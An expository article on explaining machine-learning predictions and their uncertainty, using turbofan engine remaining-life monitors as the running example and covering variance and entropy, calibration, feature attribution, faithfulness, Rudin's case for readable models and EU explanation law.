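# Explaining machine-learning predictions and their uncertainty: which sensors matter, and whether explanations justify trust

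## Sensors, predictions and uncertainty: the background

Explaining a machine-learning prediction means describing how a model got from its inputs to its output. Many models now also estimate how uncertain their predictions are. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues observe in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* that researchers have rarely tried to explain this uncertainty. Yet it often determines whether anyone should act on the prediction. Aircraft engines are a good example because their sensors are physical instruments with known places in the machine. Mistakes also matter, since removing an engine too early wastes a working engine and removing it too late risks a failure in service.

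### An engine monitor

The goal is to predict an engine's remaining useful life, which is the number of flights, or cycles, it can still make before it fails. Airlines seldom let an engine run to failure, and manufacturers are reluctant to publish the records, so most research uses simulated engines. The standard data come from C-MAPSS, NASA's simulator of a large commercial turbofan. NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025) describes the older release, in which each row records three operating settings and 21 sensor readings for one cycle of one engine. For a newer release, N-CMAPSS, the simulator takes flight conditions recorded aboard a real commercial jet as input and simulates flights from climb to descent until the engine wears out. *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics* (2021) presents data for 128 engines simulated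 this way.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of estimating uncertainty on nine of these engines, using six to train the models and three to test them. At every time step, a model received four numbers describing the flight (altitude, Mach number, throttle position and air temperature at the fan inlet) and sixteen describing the engine (two shaft speeds, the fuel flow, and temperatures and pressures at points from the fan to the last turbine). It returned a remaining life in cycles and an uncertainty. The most accurate model, which averages the outputs of several neural networks, had root-mean-square errors, which weight large misses heavily, of 8.5, 7.4 and 4.8 cycles on the three test engines. All the models were less accurate early on, when damage was only setting in, but the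 best one also gave higher uncertainty there, which is what a maintenance planner would want.

Users usually see an output like this as a range. Nemani and colleagues give the example of a bearing with a predicted life of 120 ± 15 weeks, where ± 15 weeks is the 95% interval. If the prediction follows a bell curve, 15 weeks is 1.96 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 7.7 weeks.

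A sensor is a physical instrument or data source, and a feature is one number that goes into the model. In the 20-input monitor each sensor supplies one feature, but often the two don't match one to one. Sharma (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, gives a network the last 30 cycles from 12 sensors, so each sensor supplies 30 features, for 360 in total. Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, reduce each flight to 13 features, one average per sensor over the cruise. Anyone who wants to know which sensor matters in Sharma's network first has to group the 30 features from each sensor.

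Remaining life is also easier to predict for simulated engines than for real ones. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (Zhang, Prakash and Tang, 2026) uses records from air compressors on commercial aircraft in service. In a representative record, no sensor channel showed an obvious steady trend over the compressor's life. The paper's best indicator was surge margin, the distance between the compressor's operating point and the point where its airflow becomes unstable. Changes in operating conditions shift the surge margin about as much as thousands of flight hours of wear reduce it. Compressors of the same design can also differ in service life by a factor of three or four. Error figures from simulation are reasonably good for comparing methods, but they don't reliably show how well those methods would work in a real fleet.

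### Predictive distributions, variance and entropy

Behind the ± figure stands a predictive distribution: the model's statement of how probable each possible outcome is, given the inputs. For a model with adjustable parameters θ and training data D, the standard definition is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

where x stands for the inputs and y for the outcome. Each setting of the parameters would give its own distribution. The formula averages them all, with more weight on the settings that the training data make more plausible. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so in practice a handful of separately trained models often stands in for it, each with equal weight.

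Two numbers commonly sum up how spread out the result is. Variance is the average squared distance of the outcome from its mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the prediction. Entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over the possible outcomes:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, a fifty-fifty choice has 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits.

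Entropy and variance can give very different assessments of uncertainty. Suppose an engine will fail after either 10 or 11 cycles, with equal probability. The entropy is 1 bit and the variance is 0.25. If the outcomes were 10 and 90 cycles instead, the entropy would still be 1 bit, but the variance would be 1,600. Unlike entropy, variance depends on the distance between outcomes, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) highlights. Entropy is therefore the natural measure for categories, such as which component is failing, and variance for quantities, such as remaining life. But two distributions can have the same mean and variance and still put their probability in different places, as *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) notes. One might have a single peak around 50 cycles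 and the other a peak on either side, and a planner would treat those engines differently.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in outcomes that remains for given inputs, however much training data the model has. N-CMAPSS shows where it can come from, because its makers added the randomness deliberately. Each engine starts with a small random amount of wear. Random draws also set how much energy a component can absorb before a fault begins and the constants that govern how fast the fault then grows. Sensor noise is added to the simulator's readings. Two engines with identical readings today can therefore fail at different times.

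Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, such as too few training examples or a type of model that suits the problem badly. Many different rules can fit the data from six engines but give different predictions for a seventh. Data from more engines would eliminate some of those rules. The usual way to measure this uncertainty is to train several models separately and see how much their predictions differ.

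Where the line falls depends on the choice of model and inputs, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress, and the division has its critics. The standard arithmetic is simple all the same. It rests on the law of total variance:

Var(y | x, D) = E[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var(E[y | x, θ])

The left side is the total variance. The first term on the right is the average of the individual models' predicted variances, and it counts as aleatoric. The second is the variance of their means, and it counts as epistemic. To prove this, note that for any one model, the average of y² equals the variance plus the square of the mean. Averaging this over the models and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the two terms.

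Three models that receive the same readings might predict remaining lives of 10, 12 and 14 cycles, with variances of 1, 2 and 3.

- The average variance is (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2.
- The overall mean is 12. The three means lie −2, 0 and 2 away from it, so their variance is (4 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 2.67.
- The total is 2 + 2.67 = 4.67, a standard deviation of about 2.2 cycles.

More than half of the variance here comes from disagreement among the models, and more data could in principle remove that part. The other 2 would stay. (Dividing by three gives the exact variance of the combined distribution. A statistician who regards the three as a sample from all the models one might have trained would divide by two and get 4 instead of 2.67. With so few models the choice matters.)

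The split is only as reliable as the model outputs used to compute it. If every model predicts too small a variance, the aleatoric term is too small. If all three models share a mistake, their predictions agree and the epistemic term does not reveal the mistake.

Entropy splits in the same way. The entropy of the averaged distribution equals the average entropy of the individual models plus the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model, which measures how much the models disagree. Suppose two models judge whether an engine is faulty. If both give a probability of 50%, the averaged prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 100% and the other 0%, the average and its entropy are the same, but the uncertainty is all epistemic. A user who sees only the average cannot tell these cases apart, even though more training data might resolve the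 uncertainty in the second case and would not reduce it in the first.

### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated uncertainty and its observed error. If a model gives 95% intervals for 1,000 engines, about 950 of the true lifetimes should fall inside them. The fraction that falls inside is called the coverage. If only 800 lifetimes fall inside, the intervals are too narrow and the model is overconfident. If 995 do, the intervals are too wide and the model is underconfident.

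A model's stated uncertainty can become less reliable far from its training data. Nemani and colleagues fitted a curve to eight noisy points with Gaussian process regression, a method whose stated uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, and tested it on 100 other points. The 90% intervals contained 95% of the test points, so the model was slightly underconfident. When they made the test range three times as wide, so that most of it lay beyond the training data, calibration got worse and the model shifted towards overconfidence. They attribute this to errors that can keep growing with distance while the stated uncertainty levels off.

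The models tended to be overconfident on the turbofan engines too. For the most accurate model, stated and observed coverage differed by an average of 5.8 percentage points on one test engine and about 15 on each of the other two. Three engines are too few to judge the method, but overconfidence is a more dangerous error than underconfidence.

Even perfectly calibrated predictions can be uninformative, or unreliable for some kinds of cases. A monitor that ignored every sensor and gave the fleet's whole distribution of lifetimes as its prediction for each engine could be well calibrated but useless. Coverage is also an average over cases. Suppose nine flights in ten are short, and the intervals cover 97% of those but only 77% of the long ones. Overall coverage is exactly 95%, but an engineer responsible for a long-haul engine is relying on intervals labelled 95% that have only 77% coverage.

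### How models produce an uncertainty figure

Four methods are common. The most direct gives the network a second output, for the variance. Training then penalises each prediction by log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ², where μ is the predicted mean and σ² the predicted variance. This penalty is lowest on average when the predicted variance equals the expected squared error, so the network is penalised for stating too much or too little uncertainty. This method captures only aleatoric uncertainty. An ensemble adds an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by training several networks, commonly five, from different random starting values and measuring how much their predictions disagree. Monte Carlo dropout gives a similar estimate with less computation by using a single network. It switches off a random selection of the network's units at prediction time, repeats this many times and records how much the predictions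 vary. Conformal prediction works with any model. In its simplest form, the model is tested on, for example, 99 engines that were not used in training, its errors are ranked by size, and the 95th smallest becomes the ± figure. The true life of a new engine then falls inside the interval with a probability of at least 95%, provided that the new engine is statistically interchangeable with the 99.

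These methods do not perform equally well. Gillis and Trappenberg call ensembles the gold standard and find that dropout tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. Ensembles can fail there too. In a test problem with two clusters of training points, Nemani and colleagues found that an ensemble and dropout both assigned low uncertainty to 200 points far from either cluster. Conformal intervals guarantee coverage only on average, and they do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. An explanation of a prediction's uncertainty is therefore an explanation of one method's estimate, including that method's errors.

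### Feature attribution and readable models

Feature attribution scores each feature by how much it contributed to a chosen output of the model. Suppose a monitor predicts 40 cycles for one engine, against a fleet average of 65. An attribution might assign 15 cycles of the 25-cycle difference to exhaust temperature, 8 to core speed and 2 to fuel flow. Methods differ in how they calculate these shares. The Shapley value, a well-known method, averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be revealed.

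Attribution methods can also explain outputs other than the prediction. Iversen and colleagues apply standard attribution methods to the variance output of a trained network, which gives each feature a score for its contribution to the uncertainty. This is called uncertainty attribution, and it can rank the features quite differently from attribution for the prediction. For example, altitude might hardly change the predicted life but still account for most of the variance.

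Scores of this kind come from a second procedure that probes a trained network nobody can read, and its description of the network may be wrong. The alternative is a model simple enough to read. Henry and colleagues built one for N-CMAPSS engines from 411 if-then rules with 333 adjustable numbers. Roughly, one rule sets the high-pressure compressor's loss of efficiency to a particular small value if the temperature at the compressor's outlet is high, the pressure in the bypass duct is low and the pressure at the burner outlet is medium. Further rules convert the health of each component into a damage index, and the damage into a remaining life. The model's error was 11.5 cycles across all fault types. Opaque models with about 10,000 to 4 million parameters have published errors of 6.2 to 12.5 cycles, though on different test sets and inputs, and Henry and colleagues decline to rank their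 model against them.

Readable rules are most useful when the model fails. When Henry and colleagues kept all engines with an isolated fan fault out of training and then tested on them, the error rose to 19.6 cycles. The intermediate values show that the damage index rose only part of the way as these engines wore out, because average cruise readings do not isolate the fan's condition. A model without such an index could make the same error without revealing the cause. The rules still take work to read, since a temperature can count as partly medium and partly high, and up to eight rules can then contribute to a single health estimate.

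Users of an opaque network have only the explanations produced after its predictions. An engineer might receive a predicted life of 40 cycles, with a 95% interval from 10 to 70. If most of that width comes from one pressure sensor, she can send someone to check it. If it comes from the route the aircraft flies, no repair will help, and she must either accept the risk or set the prediction aside. She needs to know which sensors the uncertainty comes from, and whether knowing this justifies trusting the monitor or only makes her more confident in it.

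## What an adequate explanation of a prediction and its uncertainty must do

An engineer who asks why a monitor predicts 40 cycles could get an accurate account of the network's arithmetic, a short explanation that sounds right to anyone who knows engines, or a hint that happens to help her make the right decision. Researchers have called all of these "interpretable". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, concluded that the word has no agreed meaning and that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first define it. The main candidate standards are faithfulness, plausibility, usefulness, completeness and contrast, and an explanation can meet some of them while failing others badly.

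### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on models that process text, describes a system in which one part makes predictions and another writes explanations for them. The second part is trained on explanations written by people, so it learns to produce sentences that people would accept, but nothing makes those sentences match the first part's computation. For example, a generator trained on maintenance reports might write that high exhaust temperature points to turbine wear, even if the network making the prediction had ignored exhaust temperature.

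Jacovi and Goldberg think a convincing but false explanation may be the worst kind for someone to act on. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that looked wrong would at least have made the judge suspicious.

Asking experts whether an explanation looks right therefore does not test its faithfulness. They do not know how the model works, so they can only compare the explanation with their own reasoning. This matters most when the model is wrong, because a faithful explanation of a bad prediction will often look absurd, and the engineer needs to see that absurdity.

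It is harder to state exactly what faithfulness requires. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition, only three assumptions behind the tests that researchers use. They set these out without endorsing them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Near-identical cases should then have near-identical explanations.
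- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest. Feature scores rely on something like this.

All three can fail. The third fails if a high temperature is normal at take-off and alarming in cruise, because the temperature's contribution then depends on altitude. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a case that counts against the first. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, beyond the correlations of race with age and criminal history. A model fitted to another model's outputs can match them closely and still use different features. Similarly,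 if an engine's two shaft speeds rise and fall together, an explanation could attribute a prediction to one speed when the network uses the other.

No short explanation captures everything a large network does, so nearly every method would fail a strict yes-or-no test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and regions of the input space. For example, an attribution method might describe a monitor well in steady cruise but badly during climb. An engineer who knows this can still use the method in cruise.

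### Usefulness

An explanation is useful if it helps someone do a task better, such as choosing which engine to remove. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls this utility and treats it as a separate standard. It has to be separate because a false explanation can still be useful, as an imaginary system from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. The system highlights parts of a text as the reasons for its answer, but they are never the real reasons. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones.

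The help these users get comes from a hidden signal of whether the model is right. An accurate statement of uncertainty would help them just as much without misinforming them about the model. It is just as easy to produce a faithful explanation that doesn't help. An engineer with ten minutes to decide could do very little with a correct list of 360 feature scores for Sharma's network.

A false explanation might still help people make better decisions. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of how people explain things to one another, allows that persuading the user could sometimes matter more than conveying the true cause when the goal is to create trust. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may end up, deliberately or not, with misleading ones. He compares them to admissions officers who cite "leadership" when the real reason is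 race or gender. Lipton's worry is the stronger one for an engine monitor, because the engineer will apply what she learns from today's explanation to next month's engines. A false belief about the network will eventually lead her to override a good prediction or accept a bad one.

### True of the model, false of the world

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still mislead people who act on it. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. The explanation "asthma lowered this patient's predicted risk" is therefore faithful. But a hospital that took it as a medical fact and gave asthma patients less urgent care would endanger them and destroy the pattern the model relied on.

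The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation makes the distinction precise. On this account, X causes Y if an intervention on X, meaning an outside change that can affect Y only through X, would change Y. Explaining an outcome means showing how it would have differed if its causes had been different. In the pneumonia example, two separate interventions are possible. Editing the patient's record from "no asthma" to "asthma" and rerunning the model lowers the predicted risk, whereas withholding the aggressive treatment raises the real risk.

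An engine monitor could mislead in the same way. Suppose an airline repairs every engine as soon as its vibration rises, and those engines then run for a long time. A network trained on the airline's records might learn to predict a longer life when vibration is high. The explanation "Vibration added 12 cycles" would describe the network correctly but would be very bad advice for a mechanic. Readable models do not prevent this mistake. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

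An explanation of a prediction should therefore make clear that it describes the model. It is still useful, because a doctor who learns that asthma lowered the predicted risk can see that something is wrong, though only with knowledge from outside the model.

### Completeness and contrast

A complete explanation would list every input, every parameter and every step of the calculation. It would be faithful by construction, but for most networks nobody could use it. Lipton's strictest notion of transparency requires that a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Assuming one multiplication per parameter, a person working continuously at one multiplication per second would need nearly three hours for the smallest of the published N-CMAPSS networks, which has about 10,000 parameters, and 46 days for the largest, which has 4 million.

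People seldom want a complete explanation. Miller's review found that they usually ask why one thing (the fact) happened instead of another (the foil), even if they don't mention the foil. Miller gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of small animals. To explain why it labelled a picture "spider" and not "beetle", it is enough to say that the animal has eight legs, since beetles have six. The explanation can leave out the eyes, wings and stinger. The philosopher Peter Lipton, whom Miller cites, argued that such contrastive questions are easier to answer because only the differences between the two cases matter.

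The choice of foil can change which sensor is the right answer. The monitor predicts 40 cycles against a fleet average of 65 and assigns 15 cycles of the difference to exhaust temperature, 8 to core speed and 2 to fuel flow. If these effects simply add up, returning a reading to the fleet average would restore its share of the lost cycles.

- Why 40 cycles and not 65? All three readings are needed for the answer.
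- Why remove the engine now, if the airline removes engines below 50 cycles? Exhaust temperature is the answer. Returning it to average would raise the prediction to 55, while core speed alone would raise it only to 48 and fuel flow to 42.
- Why 40 cycles when the engine on the other wing has 48? If both engines run equally hot, exhaust temperature cannot be the answer, although it has the highest score. The difference could lie entirely in core speed.

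The second answer also fits a formal definition of cause by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which Miller recommends to AI researchers. Informally, a set of conditions caused an event if the conditions and the event both occurred, if the event would not have occurred had the conditions been different, and if the set contains no unnecessary conditions. High exhaust temperature passes all three tests, core speed alone fails the second, and exhaust temperature together with fuel flow fails the third.

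Not every question has a foil. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber, who classified explanatory questions, think people sometimes ask how something came about simply because they are curious. When there is a foil, a system may have no way to find out what it is. Attribution methods use a built-in comparison, such as the fleet average. If the engineer has the other wing's engine in mind, the scores may be faithful without answering her question.

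A counterfactual explanation makes the contrast explicit by giving a change to the inputs that would have led to another outcome. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) presents it as a way to put Miller's findings into practice. Rudin's example is a refused loan that the applicant would have got with $1,000 less debt. She doubts that such explanations are enough for serious decisions, partly because the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest one for a given person, and partly because the database may omit relevant facts. *Semantics and explanation* also warns that, for neural networks, the search for a small change can produce an adversarial example, an input altered so slightly that a person would see no reason for the output to change.

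### Rudin's argument for readable models

If explanations of opaque models have so many ways to go wrong, it may be better not to need them. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions developers should build models that people can read. Her argument has five premises:

1. An explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, and one could use the explanation instead.
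2. Partial faithfulness is not enough when the stakes are high. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when.
3. A readable model is its own explanation, and a faithful one.
4. Where the data consist of meaningful features, a readable model is usually about as accurate as an opaque one.
5. Readable models take more work to build, but a flawed decision costs more than an analyst's time.

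The first premise holds for one type of explanation, a second model meant to reproduce the behaviour of the original model. Other explanations can be exactly true without replacing the model. For example, anyone with access to the monitor can rerun it to check the claim that it would have predicted 55 cycles with exhaust temperature at the fleet average. Rudin makes the good point in reply that a true explanation may still leave out too much. She shows two nearly identical heat maps of the parts of a picture that a network used, one as evidence that the picture shows a Siberian husky and the other as evidence that it shows a flute. Knowing which parts the network used therefore does not tell anyone how it used them.

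Rudin's second premise is too strong as stated, because engineers work every day with instruments that are sometimes wrong, knowing roughly how often and under what conditions they fail. Jacovi and Goldberg's graded standard would provide that knowledge for explanations. Where nobody has measured how often and when explanations fail, Rudin's conclusion holds. She also grants that imperfect explanations can expose errors. One network for diagnosing pneumonia had learned to use the word "portable", printed on X-ray images from a certain type of machine. Rudin writes that even an explanation of an opaque model would have revealed this.

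Jacovi and Goldberg dispute the third premise, arguing that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs evidence. Researchers had made this claim about attention weights, which show how strongly a network weights each word, but later work cast doubt on it. Lipton adds that a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Rudin accepts that readability comes in degrees and differs between fields. For example, an engineer can read each of the 411 rules in the engine model by Henry and colleagues, but cannot keep them all in mind at once.

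The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, and Rudin has evidence for it. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules made correct and incorrect predictions at rates similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. In Rudin's work on New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to read the results and correct the data led to much larger improvements. Simpler models also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one.

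Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results elsewhere. The models whose error is within a small margin of the best model's form what researchers call the Rashomon set. With limited data, this set is often large and varied, so it probably includes a simple model. Rudin presents this as a conjecture, and it is plausible, but it guarantees nothing for any particular dataset. Her best examples are tables of a few meaningful facts about each person, whereas engine data are long series of correlated readings. Lipton found in medical time series that linear models could approach the accuracy of neural networks only with heavily engineered inputs, which were themselves hard to interpret. The published errors for N-CMAPSS engines come from different test sets, so they do not establish whether simple models can match complex ones on engine data.

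A reader can accept Rudin's policy proposals without accepting her full argument. The stronger proposal would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. The weaker one would require developers to report how accurate readable alternatives are. An airline could reasonably ask anyone selling it a monitor for the same information.

### What explaining uncertainty adds

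Even when a model is readable, its uncertainty still needs explaining. The equally good models in the Rashomon set may make different predictions for the same engine, and this disagreement is epistemic uncertainty. An airline that uses only the most readable of these models can see how it reached its prediction, but not whether the others disagree.

Explaining uncertainty means answering a new contrastive question, such as why the interval runs from 10 to 70 cycles rather than from 30 to 50. Iversen and colleagues point out that an answer lets an expert judge whether the source of the uncertainty matters in this case and what would reduce it. A good explanation should therefore link each source of uncertainty to an action, or make clear that no action is available.

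| Source of the uncertainty | Type | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Few training engines like this one | Epistemic | Records from more such engines |
| A noisy sensor | Aleatoric | A better sensor, or an average of several readings |
| A part whose condition no sensor measures | Aleatoric | An inspection or a new sensor |
| Future weather and routes | Aleatoric | Nothing today, so the plan must allow for it |

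Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a fixed set of inputs. A better sensor might reduce it once the developers have retrained the model on the new readings. The engineer cannot tell from a list of features alone which row of the table applies to her case. For example, the method of Iversen and colleagues attributes only aleatoric uncertainty, so it does not cover the first row.

The size of the possible improvement matters too. If the distribution is normal, a 95% interval of 40 ± 30 cycles corresponds to a standard deviation of 15.3 and a variance of 234. Suppose disagreement between models accounts for 84 of that variance. Even if the airline removed all of it with new data, the remaining variance of 150 would give an interval of 40 ± 24. A 36% reduction in variance would narrow the interval by only 20%.

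Causes also matter when explaining uncertainty. Miller's review found that statistical generalisations rarely satisfy people unless a cause comes with them. An engineer who learns that dust on a route wears the compressor blades unevenly knows what to inspect, which she wouldn't if she learned only that engines on that route vary more. An attribution can at best point her towards the route, and an engineer would still have to find the dust.

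None of this helps the engineer much if the stated uncertainty is wrong. Suppose a monitor's 95% intervals contain only 80% of the true lifetimes, and its errors follow a bell curve centred on the prediction. The real standard deviation is then 1.53 times the stated one, and the stated variance is only 43% of the real variance. Even a perfect explanation of the stated variance would leave out more than half of the real variance. If the model understates every engine's uncertainty by the same factor, the ranking of the sensors may still be right. If it is overconfident mainly on long flights, the explanation will understate the importance of flight length, which is what the engineer needs to know. Iversen and colleagues checked that their models were well calibrated before explaining them. A developer might still want to explain a badly calibrated model to find out what went wrong.

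### When age changes the uncertainty but not the prediction

Explaining a prediction does not explain its uncertainty. For example, Iversen and colleagues point out that a model's predictions might be more uncertain for certain age groups, even if the training data contain equal numbers of people of every age. An explanation of the prediction alone would not reveal this difference.

An explanation that covers only the prediction can leave out the reason for a decision. In a hypothetical example, a lender's model predicts how much money applicants will have left at the end of each month. It predicts €500 for two applicants who differ only in age, with a standard deviation of €200 for the 22-year-old and €50 for the 45-year-old. The 95% intervals are therefore €108 to €892 for the younger applicant and €402 to €598 for the older one. The lender requires the lower end to be at least €200, so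 it refuses the younger applicant and accepts the older one.

If she asks which features determined the prediction, a method that scores features by changing the inputs will give age a score of zero, because changing her age in the model never changes the €500. This explanation is faithful to the output it describes, and it will probably also look plausible and perhaps reassuringly fair. But age is the whole reason for the refusal. Applied to the variance, the same method would attribute the entire difference between 40,000 and 2,500 to age.

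Iversen and colleagues demonstrated the effect on artificial data with 75 features. Seventy of these set the average outcome, and the other five affected only its spread. Attribution for the variance identified all five, while attribution for the prediction missed them. The researchers kept the two groups separate so that the right answer would be clear, but they expect the groups to overlap in real data. It is therefore probably rare for attribution for the prediction to miss every feature that affects the spread, and much more common for it to miss only some.

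The lender's response should depend on the source of the spread. If young people's finances really vary more, records from more young people will not narrow the interval, but better information about each applicant, such as a job contract, might.

### The legal standard

European courts have had to decide what explanation a refused applicant can demand. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The credit company told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that heard the case, this information suggested that she was creditworthy, although her actual profile had led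 to the refusal. If that is right, the explanation was unfaithful.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that she had a genuine right to an explanation, and its requirements come close to the standards above. The explanation must be faithful, in that it describes the procedure and principles "actually applied", and useful, in that it is concise and intelligible enough for her to contest the decision. It need not be complete, and completeness would not be enough. An expert in the Austrian case had recommended disclosing the formula, but neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the standard. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

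The judgment answers Rudin's 2018 question of whether European law requires explanations to be accurate or complete. The applicant still cannot always check the explanation herself, because a company that believes the information includes a trade secret must turn to an authority or court, which weighs the interests involved (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025).

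This right applies now, but only to decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier judgment, SCHUFA (2023), the court interpreted this condition broadly. A credit score itself counts as such a decision if another company draws strongly on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the EU's legislators in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

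Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers decisions in which a human took part, which the GDPR right often does not.

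Only Article 86 has started to apply. In July 2026 an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including Article 13. *Article 113*, which sets the Act's timetable, now delays Article 13 until 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in regulated products the date is 2 August 2028, according to the summary *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 86 belongs to a chapter with no special date, so on the face of the text it has applied since 2 August 2026. Its effect before December 2027 is less certain, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only then.

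These laws deal unevenly with uncertainty. The CJEU's standard covers the procedure a lender actually applied, so a lender that refuses people because their intervals are too wide would presumably have to tell them so, but one that never estimates its uncertainty has nothing to disclose. Article 13 goes further in one respect by requiring the instructions for a high-risk system to state its expected accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people, which could reveal that a model is less reliable for young people. The GDPR and Article 86 protect people affected by decisions, so neither gives anyone a right to an explanation of an engine's predicted life, and an airline that wants one has to ask for it in the contract.

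## What it means for a sensor to drive uncertainty

Suppose an airline's contract requires the supplier of an engine monitor to name the sensor that drives the uncertainty of each prediction. The supplier could meet that requirement in at least five ways, because "drives" could mean any of the following:

1. The sensor's present reading makes the stated variance higher than average.
2. The sensor's own measurement noise passes into the prediction.
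3. Losing the sensor would raise the uncertainty.
4. A different reading would lower the uncertainty.
5. The sensor is faulty, or its reading is outside the range seen in training.

Different definitions of "driving uncertainty" can pick out different sensors, and the same sensor may raise uncertainty under one definition and lower it under another. An engineer who confuses the definitions might replace a working sensor or leave a broken one in place.

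### One prediction, five answers

Take a monitor with two sensors. An exhaust temperature sensor supplies X1, scaled so that one unit is worth one cycle of remaining life. A dust detector at the engine's intake supplies X2, which is 1 on dusty routes and 0 on clean ones. Remaining life, counted from the fleet average, is

Y = X1 + noise

X1 and the noise both follow bell curves. X1 has a variance of 9, and the noise has a variance of 1 + 4·X2, which is 1 on clean routes and 5 on dusty ones. Half the engines fly dusty routes, and the temperature does not depend on the route. Assume the monitor has learned all this exactly, so its stated variance is correct and includes no epistemic uncertainty. The engine in question flies a dusty route.

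Its stated variance is 5 and the fleet average is 3, so the dust reading raises the variance by 2. The temperature reading contributes nothing because the variance is the same at every temperature. An explanation of the prediction would give all the credit to temperature and none to dust, just as the lender's explanation gave age a score of zero.

The answer is different for measurement noise. If the exhaust sensor has random errors with a variance of 0.25, the best possible estimate of the true temperature still leaves a variance of 9 × 0.25 / 9.25, or about 0.24. A monitor that has learned how noisy the sensor is would raise its stated variance to 5.24. A monitor trained on clean readings would treat noisy readings as exact, so its stated variance would stay at 5 while its squared errors averaged 5.25. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) lists miscalibrated sensors and lost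 data connections among the causes of such errors. Its method draws many hypothetical readings from the distribution of the error and recomputes the explanation for each. The same sampling, applied to the prediction of the monitor trained on clean readings, would give a variance of 0.25.

Losing the exhaust sensor would raise the variance from 5 to 14, because temperature would no longer explain the other 9. Losing the dust detector would instead lower the stated variance on dusty routes from 5 to 3, because the monitor could report only the average, although nobody would have learned anything. The actual variance on those routes would still be 5, so intervals labelled 95% would contain only 87% of the lifetimes there.

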